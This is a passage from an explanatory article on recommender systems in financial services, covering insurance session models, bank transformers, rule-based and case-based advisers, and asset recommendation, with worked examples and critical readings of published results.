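1. The software turns each visit into a list of 0s and 1s. Each position stands for a section of the website, an object or a type of action, and a 1 means that it occurred at least once during the visit. The order of actions within the visit is lost.
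2. Starting with the earliest visit, the network updates its hidden state once per visit.
3. After the last visit, it converts the hidden state into a separate probability for each of the 16 products, because customers sometimes buy several at once.

The update in step 2 uses a gated recurrent unit (GRU). If s is the current visit, h_old the previous hidden state and h_new the next one, then:

- update gate: z = σ(W_z s + U_z h_old)
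- reset gate: r = σ(W_r s + U_r h_old)
- candidate: c = tanh(W s + U(r × h_old))
- new hidden state: h_new = (1 − z) × h_old + z × c

The W and U terms are tables of weights, which the network adjusts during training. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1. The reset gate controls how much of the old summary goes into the candidate, and the update gate controls how much of the candidate replaces the old summary.

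Suppose one number in the hidden state is 0.2 and the candidate for it is 0.8. If z is 0.75, the new value is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.65, so the visit changes the summary a lot. If z is 0.1, the new value is only 0.26. In principle, a network can learn to change its summary a lot when a customer looks up accident insurance and hardly at all when the same customer pays a bill.

Training uses a penalty called cross-entropy, which is −log(p) for each product the customer bought and −log(1 − p) for each product the customer didn't buy, where p is the predicted probability of purchase. For a policy that the customer bought, a prediction of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.11, while a prediction of 0.1 gives a penalty of 2.30.

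The team also tried two other ways of feeding in the visits. Cross-sessions Concat joins the actions from all visits into one long sequence, so the order of every action counts. Cross-sessions Auto uses an extra network to compress each visit into a list of numbers from which the visit can be reconstructed.

### Predicting when the customer will buy

Cross-entropy does not distinguish a customer who will buy next week from one who will buy next year. Bruun and colleagues therefore also tested training the network to predict the number of days until the customer buys each product.

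Most customers don't buy most products during the period the data cover. If someone hasn't bought boat insurance by the last day, the insurer knows only that the time until purchase is longer than the time observed. Statisticians call such data censored. Recording the customer as someone who will never buy would be wrong, and dropping all such cases would discard most of the data.

The solution is to predict a probability distribution over the waiting time Y. The team uses the Weibull distribution, which has two parameters, α and β. Its probabilities for whole days are:

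- P(Y = y) = exp(−(y ÷ α)^β) − exp(−((y + 1) ÷ α)^β)
- P(Y > y) = exp(−((y + 1) ÷ α)^β)

If the customer bought the product after y days, the penalty is −log P(Y = y). If the data end after y days and the customer still hasn't bought it, the penalty is −log P(Y > y).

Censored cases, the customers who haven't bought yet, also contribute to training. When β = 1, α = 30 means an average wait of about a month, and α = 300 means about ten months. For a customer who still hasn't bought after 99 days, the penalty is 100 ÷ 30, or 3.33, when α is 30, but only 0.33 when α is 300. Training therefore moves the prediction towards a longer wait without an invented purchase date. For a customer who bought on day 10, the penalty is 3.75 when α is 30 and 5.74 when α is 300, so the shorter wait fits better. To make recommendations, the network ranks products by their median predicted waiting time, shortest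 first.

The method keeps the Weibull parameter β between 0 and 1, so the predicted chance of buying on any given day falls as time passes. This suits interest that fades after a visit to the website. It is less suitable when the customer is likely to buy around a known future date, such as the renewal of a rival's policy, because the chance of buying should then rise as the date approaches. However, the network can revise its prediction after a new visit.

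### The comparison on 16 insurance products

Bruun and colleagues trained the models on the earliest 90% of purchases and tested them on the most recent 10%, about 5,400 purchases. This split is sensible because a real system also has to predict future purchases from past data. They removed 54 purchases from the training data because the visits that led to them also appeared in the test data.

Every method, including random choice, ranked all 16 products and was subject to the rule that add-ons need a base policy. The table gives the hit rate at 3 and the mean reciprocal rank (MRR@3), which counts a purchased product as 1 in first place, ½ in second, ⅓ in third and 0 if it isn't in the top three.

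| Method | Main information used | HR@3 | MRR@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Most popular products | Total sales | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| GRU4REC, last visit only | Website visits | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| GRU4REC, all recent visits | Website visits | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Matrix factorisation (SVD) | Holdings | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Demographic network | Area averages and holdings | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Best nearest-neighbour model | Website visits | 0.81 | 0.68 |
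| Cross-sessions Encode | Website visits | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Cross-sessions Encode with demographics | Website visits and area averages | 0.85 | 0.73 |

The nearest-neighbour model in this table compares customers by what they did on the website, not by the products they hold. It finds the 30 customers with the most similar actions in their recent visits and recommends what those customers bought. It also raises the scores of products the customer has looked at.

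Most of the improvement comes from the information rather than the algorithm. The nearest-neighbour model scores 19 percentage points higher than the bestseller list, and the recurrent network adds only 2.5 more, or about 135 extra hits in 5,400 purchases. That difference is statistically significant, but an insurer might reasonably decide that it isn't worth the trouble. Even the longest training run took only six hours on a modest graphics chip, but an agent can explain the neighbour model's recommendation by saying that customers who did similar things on the website bought this policy.

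The nine versions of the team's own model scored between 0.827 and 0.839, and none differed significantly from the best. The versions that predicted waiting times did no better overall, but they did better when predicting after a customer's earlier visits instead of the last one. This is useful because an insurer can't tell which visit will be the last before a purchase.

The order of the visits matters little, even though the network processes them in sequence. The team shuffled the visits at random, retrained the network, and repeated this five times. HR@3 fell only from 0.838 to 0.835. They conclude that the network's advantage comes from linking particular actions to particular purchases. In the version with an attention mechanism, which learns how much weight to give each visit, the last visit got the most weight and the earlier ones got roughly equal shares. For customers with seven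 visits, the last one got about 35%.

GRU4REC's poor results also support the conclusion that choosing the right thing to predict mattered far more than any refinement of the network. GRU4REC uses the same type of network and the same kind of data, but it predicts the customer's next action on the website. For this insurer, it did barely better than recommending the bestsellers.

The team also removed one kind of action at a time and retrained the models. These are the results for Cross-sessions Encode:

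| Actions removed | Share of all actions | HR@3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.838 |
| Anything involving a specific insurance product | 20% | 0.738 |
| The pages that sell insurance | 20% | 0.753 |
| Services, such as changing one's employment | 52% | 0.803 |
| The personal account section | 63% | 0.807 |
| Claims reporting | 1% | 0.825 |

Claims actions are surprisingly useful for prediction, given how rare they are. The paper explains that they could help because a customer may try to report a claim and discover that their current policies don't cover it. But product actions matter most by a wide margin, and without them the network is no better than the demographic model.

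This makes the 0.84 look less impressive. Some of the hits must be customers who looked at travel insurance on the website and then phoned to buy it. Recommending it to them counts as a hit but doesn't change what they buy, and the test includes only people who went on to buy. Bruun and colleagues planned a live experiment as future work, and without one it is hard to know how many extra customers would find a policy they needed.

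Session models also face a form of cold start. In the later dataset from Bruun and colleagues, some buyers had only phoned the insurer, so a website model has no data on them. The models also miss life events that leave no trace on the website. Someone may get divorced or receive an inheritance without updating their account, and by the time they do, they may already have bought insurance elsewhere.

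### Popularity bias

Popularity bias is a recommender's tendency to favour products that already sell well, beyond what customers' interests justify. It arises partly because the software has the most data on those products. In the toy bank, it appeared in the account that made Ben and Cem look alike and in the single factor that gave everyone the same ranking.

The bestseller list has a hit rate of 0.62, which Bruun and colleagues attribute to the small catalogue and to the filter that removes add-ons customers can't buy. In shops and video services, the same approach is usually weak. An insurer's claim of a 65% hit rate would therefore mean little without the bestseller figure for comparison. Milliman made this comparison for its life insurer and says that its recommender clearly generated value over recommending the most popular product.

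Giving popular products high scores can be reasonable, such as when a model recommends home insurance to households that lack it. But ignoring rarer needs barely lowers a model's hit rate. If a product makes up 1% of purchases, predicting it correctly every time adds only about one percentage point. Bruun and colleagues also removed every product that made up less than 0.1% of purchases before training, because such products are hard to model. This is normal practice, but it means their models can never recommend those products, even to the few customers who need them.

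A live system can make the bias worse through the feedback loop. Customers see popular products more often and so buy more of them, and the next model trains on those purchases. Weighting products by rarity, as in the toy example, partly counteracts this but tends to lower the hit rate, so a team that picks its model by hit rate alone will usually reject the correction.

### Transformers and live tests at banks

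Since 2025, large financial firms have been replacing recurrent networks with transformers, the type of network behind large language models. A transformer compares all the events in a sequence with each other instead of updating a summary one event at a time, as a recurrent network does. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025), from the digital bank Nubank, uses a transformer to model customers' transactions because transformers are faster to train and run, the best industrial recommenders already use them, and they can connect events that are far apart, which is useful because spending is seasonal.

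*CADENCE* (2026), a paper on forecasting the cash flow of business borrowers, describes one of these models, PRAGMA, which learned from 24 billion banking events by 26 million users. Its main uses include credit scoring, fraud detection and estimating customers' value. PRAGMA improved only modestly on earlier methods at predicting whether a subscription payment would recur the next month, and a version a hundred times larger did hardly any better.

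The most relevant test for recommendation comes from the US bank Capital One. *FinTRec* (Katariya, Varma and colleagues, 2025) compares a transformer with the random forest the bank was using, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Banks like random forests because they are fairly easy to explain. The random forest's inputs were features designed by experts, such as the number of logins or product page visits in the past 7, 14 or 30 days. The transformer takes in the sequence of events directly, along with a 768-number summary of each customer's last three years of transactions, payments and statements, which a separate model produces.

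The team trained FinTRec on 90 days of website and app activity and tested it on a later week, with more than 30 million customers' sequences and over 200 items. The measure was log loss, the same penalty as cross-entropy, for predicting whether a customer would take up a marketed product. Lower is better:

| Model | Log loss |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.098 |
| Random forest with transaction summaries | 0.094 |
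| FinTRec, 1 past event | 0.114 |
| FinTRec, 5 past events | 0.084 |
| FinTRec, 50 past events | 0.048 |
| FinTRec, 120 past events | 0.044 |
| FinTRec, 120 past events, no transaction summaries | 0.061 |

With a single past event, the transformer did worse than the forest, so its advantage depends on a long history. In the insurance data, customers averaged only about two visits before a purchase. An insurer whose customers visit twice a year may therefore get little from a model that a bank with weekly logins can use. Even at Capital One, a model with only the two most important visits came within 2% of the full model on AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks customers who take up a product above those who don't.

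FinTRec also suggests that data from a bank's other services can help with cold start in a new service, but only once the new service has some data of its own. The study held out all the data from one part of the bank's app or website, such as the mobile home page, and trained the model on the rest. Without further training, the model ranked the item a customer clicked first 5% to 32% less often than a model built only for that part. After a small amount of extra training on the held-out data, which changed fewer than 5% of its parameters, it did so 14% to 24% more often than the dedicated model.

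The live results are more modest than the offline ones. Capital One tested two upgrades to its random forest on real customers and measured the present value of the products they took up, which is an estimate of what those products are worth to the bank. The researchers had also simulated each change beforehand, using past data:

| Change | Simulated gain in value | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| Better features for the random forest | up to 6% | 3.75% |
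| Transaction summaries added to that forest | up to 37.5% | 10% |
| FinTRec with transaction summaries, instead of that forest | up to 41.5% | Not yet known |

The simulations overestimated the gains, in one case by a factor of almost four. FinTRec's live result was still pending when Katariya and colleagues published their paper. They conclude that the offline results support deploying it, which seems premature. Compared with the same forest, FinTRec cut log loss by 55% and adding transaction summaries to the forest cut it by only 5%, yet the simulated gains for the two are close. In the bank's own simulation, most of the extra value comes from the transaction summaries, and the transformer adds about four points.

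## Rules written by experts, and hybrids with learned models

The models in the previous section learn from what customers have done. Constraint-based systems rely on expert rules, so they can make suggestions before anyone has bought anything. Case-based systems need fewer rules because they reuse earlier clients' solutions. Some firms combine rules with a learned model.

### How a constraint-based recommender works

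Felfernig, Friedrich and colleagues (2015), in *Constraint-Based Recommender Systems*, explain the method with a small financial example. Customer variables record the answers to questions about expertise, willingness to take risks and how long the customer wants to invest. Product variables describe what is on offer:

| Product | Expected return | Risk | Minimum investment period |
|---|---|---|---|
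| Savings | 3% | Low | 1 year |
| Bonds | 5% | Medium | 5 years |
| Equity | 9% | High | 10 years |

Some rules exclude combinations of answers. A beginner can't choose high risk, for example, and nobody can combine high risk with a short term. Other rules, called filter conditions, link answers to products:

- Short-term customers see products with a minimum period under three years, medium-term customers three to under six, and long-term customers six or more.
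- Customers who want low risk see only low-risk products, and those who accept medium risk see low-risk and medium-risk ones.
- Beginners never see high-risk products.

The software looks for products that break none of the rules. For example, a beginner who wants low risk and a short term gets a savings product.

Even this small set of rules has gaps. A cautious customer who wants to invest for ten years gets no recommendation, because the only low-risk product has a one-year minimum and the long-term rule requires a minimum of at least six years. The three questions allow 22 combinations of answers, and nine of them lead to no product. The rule about periods is at fault, since a customer can keep a savings product for longer than the minimum. In a second example, Felfernig and colleagues use a better rule, which only requires that the product's minimum period is no longer than the customer's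 investment period.

Their commercial system, CWAdvisor, has been on sale since 2002. It asks questions in stages and uses each answer to choose the next, so a beginner and an expert go through different dialogues. In finance, sales staff usually operate such systems while talking to a client. *The VITA Financial Services Sales Support Environment* (Felfernig, Isak and colleagues, 2007) describes one example, VITA, at Fundamenta, a Hungarian building and loan association. In surveys, sales representatives said that saving time with clients was a big advantage, but this doesn't show that the clients got better products.

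### When no product fits, or several do

Customers often ask for a combination that doesn't exist. In the second example from Felfernig and colleagues, a customer wants single shares, medium risk, a period of three years and a return of at least 5%. The software checks each requirement separately against each of the four products:

| Requirement | Fund A | Share A | Fund B | Share B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
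| Single shares | no | yes | no | yes |
| Medium risk | yes | no | yes | no |
| Minimum period of three years or less | no | yes | yes | no |
| Return of at least 5% | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Requirements missed | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Share A misses only one requirement, so the software would suggest it and ask the customer to give up that requirement. Checking requirements one at a time is fast, whereas testing every combination of n requirements would take 2ⁿ checks, or more than a million for 20 requirements.

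However, the customer would have to give up the limit on risk, and counting requirements treats this limit as no more important than a preference for shares over funds. Designers can fix this by giving each requirement its own weight or by marking some as fixed. *An Overview of Direct Diagnosis and Repair Techniques* (Felfernig, Reiterer and colleagues, 2021) describes a recommender called WeeVis, in which a "keep" tag prevents the software from ever suggesting a change to an answer, such as the customer's country. If the risk limit had this tag, the customer would choose between the two funds. Both would mean accepting a fund instead of shares, with a four-year minimum for Fund A or a 4% return for Fund B.

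When choosing which of the other answers to change, WeeVis treats the requirements a customer enters first as the most important, so it tends to drop the later ones. The order of questions on a form can therefore affect the advice. If the risk question comes last, the software suggests dropping the risk limit first.

When several products pass the rules, the system must rank them. A common method scores each product on a few qualities and weights the scores by how much the customer cares about each quality. For example, savings might score 10 for safety and 3 for return, and bonds 6 and 5. For a customer who gives safety a weight of 0.8 and return 0.2, savings score 8.6 and bonds 5.8. With the weights reversed, bonds score higher, at 5.2 to 4.4.

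A learned model can do the ranking instead. In an offline comparison reported by Felfernig and colleagues, the best combination removed products with rules and ranked the rest with collaborative filtering. Rules were precise when customers stated specific requirements, but often ranked poorly when many products passed the rules. In another comparison, on data from a cigar retailer, collaborative filtering was more accurate than rules for customers with ten or more recorded ratings. Few bank or insurance customers have that much history.

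### Reusing earlier clients' portfolios

Case-based systems avoid most of the rule writing. Musto, Semeraro and colleagues built one with the software company Objectway to help financial advisers propose portfolios (*Personalized Finance Advisory through Case-based Recommender Systems and Diversification Strategies*, 2015). Each case contains a client, the portfolio the client agreed to, and its return since then. A portfolio is a mix of asset classes with, for example, 40% in euro bonds and 15% in emerging market shares.

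Five features describe the client's finances: risk profile, investment goals, horizon, experience and assets, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The others are age, sex and whether the client gets normal or extended advice. The system works in four stages:

1. Retrieve and reuse: it finds similar clients, either by exact match or by cosine similarity, and collects their portfolios.
2. Revise: it reduces these to a short list for the adviser.
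3. Review: the adviser and the client discuss and adjust a portfolio.
4. Retain: if the result is good enough, for example if the return is above a threshold, the system stores the new case.

One way to revise the list is to diversify it. The most similar client's portfolio comes first. The system then scores each remaining portfolio as:

quality = similarity of the two clients × average difference from the portfolios already on the list

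Suppose one remaining portfolio comes from a client with a similarity of 0.97 but differs from the first portfolio by only 0.05. Another comes from a client with a similarity of 0.90 and differs by 0.60. Their scores are about 0.05 and 0.54, so the second one joins the list. Another way to choose portfolios is to favour those whose asset classes have earned the most in the past.

Musto and colleagues tested the system on 1,172 clients who had agreed on portfolios with their advisers between June 2011 and June 2013. They hid each client's actual portfolio, had the system recommend others from the remaining cases, and compared average monthly returns up to January 2014. The figure for the human advisers comes from a short paper by Musto and Semeraro in *Personalization & Recommender Systems in Financial Services* (Felfernig, Tiihonen and Blazek, 2015), a volume of workshop papers.

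| Source of the portfolio | Average monthly return |
|---|---|
| Clients with exactly matching financial features | 0.11% |
| The same, ranked by past returns | 0.14% |
| Human advisers | 0.18% |
| Clients with high cosine similarity | about 0.20% |
| The same, ranked by past returns | 0.29% |

The researchers conclude that the system beats human advisers in most settings. They didn't adjust the returns for risk, arguing that the retrieval step already matches clients by risk profile. Exact matching does this, but the version that used it earned less than the advisers. Cosine similarity doesn't guarantee a match, because it compares the proportions between features and ignores their level. A client who scores 1 on all five financial features and a client who scores 5 on all of them have a cosine similarity of 1. The higher returns may therefore come partly from giving some clients riskier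 portfolios.

The test also allowed some hindsight. A client who signed in 2011 could receive a portfolio that an adviser devised in 2013, after seeing two more years of markets. A second test avoided this by choosing portfolios using only data up to January 2014, then following them for three and six months. The case-based system still did slightly better. By then the advisers' portfolios were between seven months and two and a half years old, so the comparison is a little unfair to them.

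The best version in the second test combined diversification with ranking by past returns. Musto and colleagues attribute its performance to more stable investments when markets fluctuate. But their method makes the portfolios on the adviser's list different from each other, and the client buys only one of them, so it gives the client a better choice but does not spread their money more widely.

### PicPay's hybrid, step by step

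Mendonça and colleagues combine expert rules with two filters, one random and one learned. The filters apply to promoted items, a small subset of the more than 50,000 items in PicPay's app. Promoted items are new products, profitable services, or "enablers" such as adding a credit card to the app's wallet. Putting them ahead of regular items on the home-screen panel creates a conflict of interest when an item suits the company better than the customer.

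PicPay's shuffling experiment shows why this order matters. Every item had the same chance of appearing in each place, so the first four places got more clicks because of their position, not because they held better items. An irrelevant promoted item therefore takes up one of the most valuable places on the screen.

A customer may meet the experts' constraints for several promoted items, so a filter selects which to show. PicPay uses a probabilistic filter for new products, which have too little data to train a model. This filter shows each item with probability p every time the customer opens the app.

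To choose p, the team decides how likely it is willing to make it that a customer opens the app N times without seeing the item. This probability, α, is (1 − p)^N, which rearranges to:

p = 1 − α^(1/N)

With α = 0.1 and N = 5, p is 1 − 0.1^0.2, or 0.37. Nine in ten customers then see the item within five visits, and PicPay doesn't need to track who has seen what. With four promoted items, a customer sees an average of 4 × 0.37 = 1.48 of them per visit, and none on about 16% of visits.

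Once at least 1% of the records for an item are conversions, a learned classifier takes over. It uses gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. The raw outputs of such models are often poor probabilities, so the team adjusts them to match how often customers really converted. The app shows the item only if the result reaches a threshold:

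| Promoted item | Threshold | Interested customers reached | All customers shown the item | Interest compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | 10% | 88% | 20.6% | 4.3 times |
| Open banking | 10% | 67% | 37.8% | 1.8 times |
| Personal loan | 4% | 55% | 11.4% | 4.8 times |

The last column divides the third by the fourth. People who see the loan are nearly five times as likely to want it as the average customer, but the open banking model is much less selective. The team set the thresholds based on each item's importance to the business as well as predicted interest.

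PicPay tested each filter on live customers for 14 days. The main measure was the conversion rate of the whole panel, including regular items.

| Test | Customers | Control group | Treatment group | Gain in conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 million | Experts' constraints only | Constraints and probabilistic filter | 3.2% |
| 2 | 4.4 million | Constraints and probabilistic filter | Constraints and classifier | 1.1% |

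Both gains are statistically significant, though the second is less certain (p = 0.02). They are relative, so if 5% of customers had converted before, a 3.2% gain would raise this to 5.16%. The first gain probably came from regular items. Control customers who qualified for all four promoted items saw only those unless they swiped, while the filter left two or three of the visible places free for regular items. The promoted items' own conversion rates showed no significant fall, so showing them less often did PicPay little harm.

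Both groups in each test had the same expert constraints, so neither test shows whether the constraints help. The team suggests that showing promoted items less often improves the customer experience, but it measured only conversion. A loan counted as a success whether or not it was affordable or cheaper than another lender's, and 14 days is too short to find out.

### What rules do well and where they fail

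Rules handle cold start well. A bank can write a rule for a product on the day it launches, and a new customer only has to answer the questions. Rules also make it easy to explain a recommendation, because the software can show which condition removed a product, whereas a neural network has no such condition to show.

Auditors can read the rules, and experts can test them before customers see any results. In an example from Felfernig and colleagues, an expert enters a test customer who accepts high risk and wants the highest return. One rule allows high risk only for long-term investments, and another limits long-term investments to returns of up to 9%, so no product fits this customer. The software finds the conflict and reports both rules. Firms can write legal suitability requirements as filters and test them in the same way.

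A person still has to decide what to change, because the test itself may be wrong. In an example from Felfernig and colleagues, a test specifies a computer for scientific work with an unsuitable processor and motherboard. The software correctly reports that two rules prevent this and that deleting both would make the test pass, but those rules protect the buyer. A bank that deleted rules whenever a test failed could remove safeguards in the same way.

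The main drawback of rules is upkeep, because products, prices and customers' needs keep changing. Gaps like the one for cautious long-term savers are easy to miss, especially among hundreds of rules. CWAdvisor lets product experts make many of the changes themselves through visual tools, which saved significant time in user studies.

A newer approach is to extract rules from data. Rajpal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Before Sampling*, did this at the financial software company Intuit, using 10,000 customer support conversations and nine products. They wanted to know which blank cells probably mean that the customer isn't interested. Their software generates rules with one or two conditions, such as a current account balance of $500 or less together with direct deposits of $1,200 or less. It keeps a rule for a product if:

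- enough customers with known outcomes fit the rule
- these customers clearly buy the product less often than others
- the rule adds something to simpler rules
- the effect is specific to the product, and doesn't just pick out people who rarely buy anything.

A language model then compares each surviving rule with product descriptions and the company's goals, and sends a person any rule it can't explain.

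In 94.9% of the test cases that the rules marked as negative, the customer didn't buy the product. This is 7.5% better in relative terms than simpler selection methods, which implies that those were right about 88% of the time. High precision is easy to reach here because most offers fail anyway. Using the rules instead of random selection to choose training examples also improved a recommender's score for identifying buyers by 12.5%.

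Experts can write rules about who should buy a product, whereas extracted rules only describe who buys it. For example, an expert might block loan offers to customers already struggling with debt, even if such customers often accept and purchase data alone would favor making the offer.

But experts also write rules to serve their employers. Because PicPay's conditions are secret, outsiders can't check whether they protect customers or only PicPay. The choice of rules can change what people buy. Felfernig and colleagues report that after a web shop for Cuban cigars introduced a rule-based adviser, cigars that had rarely sold before were suddenly in high demand if the adviser often recommended them.

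## Recommending investments and portfolios

A share can lose a third of its value in the month after a customer buys it, whereas a credit card does much the same job for as long as the customer keeps it. An investment recommendation that was sensible in January may therefore be a bad one by March. Barreau and Carlier (2021), in *History-Augmented Collaborative Filtering for Financial Recommendations*, observe that an online shop's suggestions can stay relevant for a couple of months, whereas interest in a financial product depends on market conditions that day. Past trades also go out of date faster for some clients than for others, so Ghiye, Barreau and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Collaborative Filtering with Personalized Time Decay Functions for Financial Product Recommendation*, reduce the weight of old trades at a different rate for each client.

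An investment also has to fit what the customer already holds. Suppose all of a customer's savings are in one bank's shares, which have a volatility (the standard deviation of yearly returns) of 20%. He is thinking of moving half the money into another share that is just as volatile. The volatility of the combined portfolio would be:

20% × √((1 + ρ) ÷ 2)

ρ is the correlation between the two shares, which is 1 if they always move together and 0 if their movements are unrelated. A second bank's shares might have a correlation of 0.9 with the first bank's, which gives 19.5%. A food producer's might have a correlation of 0.1, which gives 14.8%. If both have the same expected return, the food producer is the better recommendation for this customer, but a method that scores each share separately would rate them equally.

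### Prices, purchases or both

Price-based ranking orders assets by predicted return, highest first. A regression model uses indicators calculated from past prices, such as recent return, volatility and momentum, to predict each asset's return over a period such as the next six months. Every customer gets the same list, so the method works for new customers but ignores individual needs.

Transaction-based ranking predicts what each customer will buy, using the collaborative filtering methods that banks also use to recommend accounts and cards. Its recommendations are personalized, but it assumes that customers' past purchases are a good guide to what they should buy next.

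Hybrids use both kinds of data. Some feed the scores from several methods into another model. Others re-rank a list by portfolio optimisation, which uses expected returns, volatilities and correlations to calculate how much of each asset to hold. In *Large-scale Recommendation for Portfolio Optimization* (2021), Swezey and Charron start with matrix factorisation, which finds shares that a customer of an online broker may like. An optimiser then calculates how much of each the customer should hold, and the software ranks the shares by those amounts. Customers thus see shares that they might buy and that improve their portfolios.

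### Bonds for a bank's professional clients

Barreau and Carlier built a transaction-based system for the corporate and institutional arm of the French bank BNP Paribas. As a market maker, the bank constantly offers to buy and sell bonds and earns the difference between the two prices. Clients ask for a price by sending a request for quotation, and the bank's salespeople also contact clients with ideas. The system suggests which bonds the salespeople could mention. Its data are requests for quotation on government bonds issued by G10 countries, sent by hundreds of clients for thousands of bonds between August 2018 and September 2019.

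Ordinary matrix factorisation gives each client and each bond a fixed list of numbers. Barreau and Carlier's version updates these lists daily:

1. It looks up the last 20 bonds the client asked about and averages their lists.
2. A small neural network combines this average with the client's own fixed list.
3. It does the same for each bond, using the last 20 clients who asked about it.
4. It calculates a score from the two updated lists, as ordinary matrix factorisation does from the fixed ones.

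A client who switched from long-dated to short-dated bonds last week gets different suggestions today, even though nobody has retrained the model. The researchers tested the model on requests from September 2019, using mean average precision. This score is higher when the bonds a client asks about are near the top of that client's list and the clients who ask about a bond are near the top of that bond's list.

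| Method | Trained once | Retrained every day |
|---|---|---|
| Number of past requests | 16.9% | 20.3% |
| Matrix factorisation, best version | 20.1% | 24.5% |
| Barreau and Carlier's system | 25.0% | Not tested |

Matrix factorisation worked best with only one or two months of data and got worse with older requests added. The researchers' own system kept improving with up to a year of data. This is good evidence that old trades can worsen the recommendations of a model that ignores time. But the system's advantage over matrix factorisation shrinks to about half a percentage point if the bank retrains matrix factorisation every day, and the test covers only one month.

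The system can also work in reverse and find clients for a particular bond. This helps the bank, which risks losses if it holds a bond for too long. Salespeople may then suggest a bond because the bank wants to get rid of it.

### Eleven methods on the same customers

Sanz-Cruzado and colleagues compared eleven methods on FAR-Trans, their dataset of Greek investors. They chose 61 dates, two weeks apart, starting on 1 August 2019. On each date, every method used only earlier prices and transactions to recommend each customer ten assets they hadn't bought before. The researchers then calculated two scores based on the following six months.

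One score is the average monthly return on a portfolio split equally among the ten assets. The other, nDCG@10, measures how well the list matches what the customer later bought. A purchased asset counts 1 in first place, 0.63 in second, 0.5 in third and 0.29 in tenth. nDCG@10 is the total divided by the highest possible total, so a customer whose only purchase was third on the list gets a score of 0.5.

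| Data used | Method | nDCG@10 | Monthly return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random choice | 0.011 | 0.71% |
| Prices | Random forest | 0.024 | 2.59% |
| Prices | Linear regression | 0.022 | 2.49% |
| Prices | LightGBM (boosted decision trees) | 0.022 | 2.25% |
| Transactions | Most popular assets | 0.271 | 0.06% |
| Transactions | LightGCN (a graph neural network) | 0.340 | 0.04% |
| Transactions | Association rules | 0.256 | 0.07% |
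| Transactions | Matrix factorisation | 0.178 | 0.38% |
| Transactions | Similar customers | 0.160 | 1.19% |
| Both | Hybrid trained to predict purchases | 0.231 | 0.63% |
| Both | Hybrid trained to predict returns | 0.026 | 1.32% |
| | All assets in equal amounts | | 0.79% |
| | The customers' actual investments | | 0.18% |

LightGCN predicted purchases best, but its recommendations earned almost nothing. The random forest's recommendations earned the most, about 17% over six months compared with 5% for the market average, but it was barely better than random choice at predicting purchases. Neither hybrid was best on either measure. As with insurance, a simple popularity list is hard to beat. Only LightGCN predicted purchases better, partly because 12 assets account for more than half of the transactions in the data.

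Methods that predict purchases earn little because customers' own choices earned little. McCreadie and Sanz-Cruzado Puig (2023), in *Infinitech Pilot 6*, a summary for the National Bank of Greece, show that LightGCN beat the market only in periods when customers did. They also simulated customers who always bought one of the 50 assets about to earn the most, and methods trained on these customers gave profitable recommendations. This supports the explanation, although no bank has such customers to train on.

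The price-based returns are probably overstated. The benchmark includes neither trading costs nor risk, and the data leave out assets with long gaps in their prices. The researchers also chose each method's settings by the returns they produced on three dates, two of which fall inside the test period. This may slightly favour the price-based methods, and it means the other methods were not tuned to predict purchases. In the earlier summary for the bank, which used 29 dates, linear regression did best, not the random forest. Professional fund managers also try to pick assets that will earn high returns, and most fail. According to InvestmentNews' *Active managers face shrinking odds of beating indexes, Morningstar finds*, only 21% of active funds both survived and beat passive alternatives over the ten years to 2025.

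### Copying the most successful investors

If ordinary customers choose badly, a recommender could learn from the most successful ones instead. *Impact of Expert-Following Strategies in Financial Asset Recommendation* (Unno, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) tests this on the FAR-Trans dataset. The method treats the 5% of investors whose portfolios had earned the most as experts. To score an asset, it multiplies the number of times each expert bought it by that expert's return, then adds up the results. For example, if one expert earned 50% and bought a share twice, and another earned 20% and bought it once, the share scores 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.2.

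The method's top ten assets earned 24.6% over six months, against 8.0% for the market average and 10.0% for the most popular assets. They also matched customers' later purchases nearly as well as the popularity list did (nDCG 0.176 compared with 0.201). The team concludes that the method resolves the conflict between earning high returns and matching what customers buy.

Their own results are less encouraging about risk. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above a safe rate, set here at zero, divided by volatility. It was 1.2 for the experts' assets and 3.3 for the market average, so the experts' portfolio had much more risk for each unit of return. Some of the market's advantage may be artificial, because the price of an asset that rarely trades also rarely moves, which makes the asset look safe.

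A follow-up by several of the same researchers deals with both problems. Unno, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *One Basket, Many Experts*, kept only 92 exchange-listed shares and retested the older methods on them. Again, none was best at both predicting purchases and earning a good return for the risk. The experts' favourite shares tend to rise and fall together, so the researchers replaced the bottom two of the ten with the shares least correlated with the rest:

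| Method | Sharpe ratio | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular shares | 1.32 | 0.444 |
| LightGCN | 1.65 | 0.409 |
| Random forest | 2.33 | 0.088 |
| All 92 shares in equal amounts | 2.16 | 0.065 |
| Experts' ten favourites | 1.79 | 0.391 |
| Experts' top eight and two replacements | 2.06 | 0.377 |

The replacements improved the Sharpe ratio but slightly reduced predicted purchases. The gain came from the new shares' higher returns, which are less dependable than diversification. The portfolio didn't become less volatile, even when the team replaced four shares, because the new shares' higher individual volatility cancelled out the benefit of their lower correlation. When the researchers replaced four shares and tested six separate half-year periods instead of overlapping ones, the Sharpe ratio improved in four of the six, and the average gain was not statistically significant.

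Costs also limit the method. The researchers estimate that replacing two shares still pays for a customer investing €100,000, but not for one investing €300,000. The bank's customers typically traded only about €315 a day of each replacement share, compared with €22,000 for the experts' favourites. If a hundred customers each put €1,000 into the same recommended share, their orders would total over 300 times what the bank's customers usually trade in a day. The effect on the share's price would be smaller than that suggests because it also trades outside the bank, but the cost estimates don't include customers buying at the same time.

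### How a robo-adviser builds a portfolio

A robo-adviser is an automated service that turns a questionnaire into an investment portfolio and manages it. It usually avoids picking winners. *Agentic AI* (2026) describes the standard process:

1. The customer answers questions about finances, goals, how long the money can stay invested and attitude to risk.
2. An algorithm uses the answers to put the customer in a risk category.
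3. Each category has a model portfolio of exchange-traded funds, which are funds that trade like shares and usually track an index.
4. The service invests new contributions and rebalances the portfolio.

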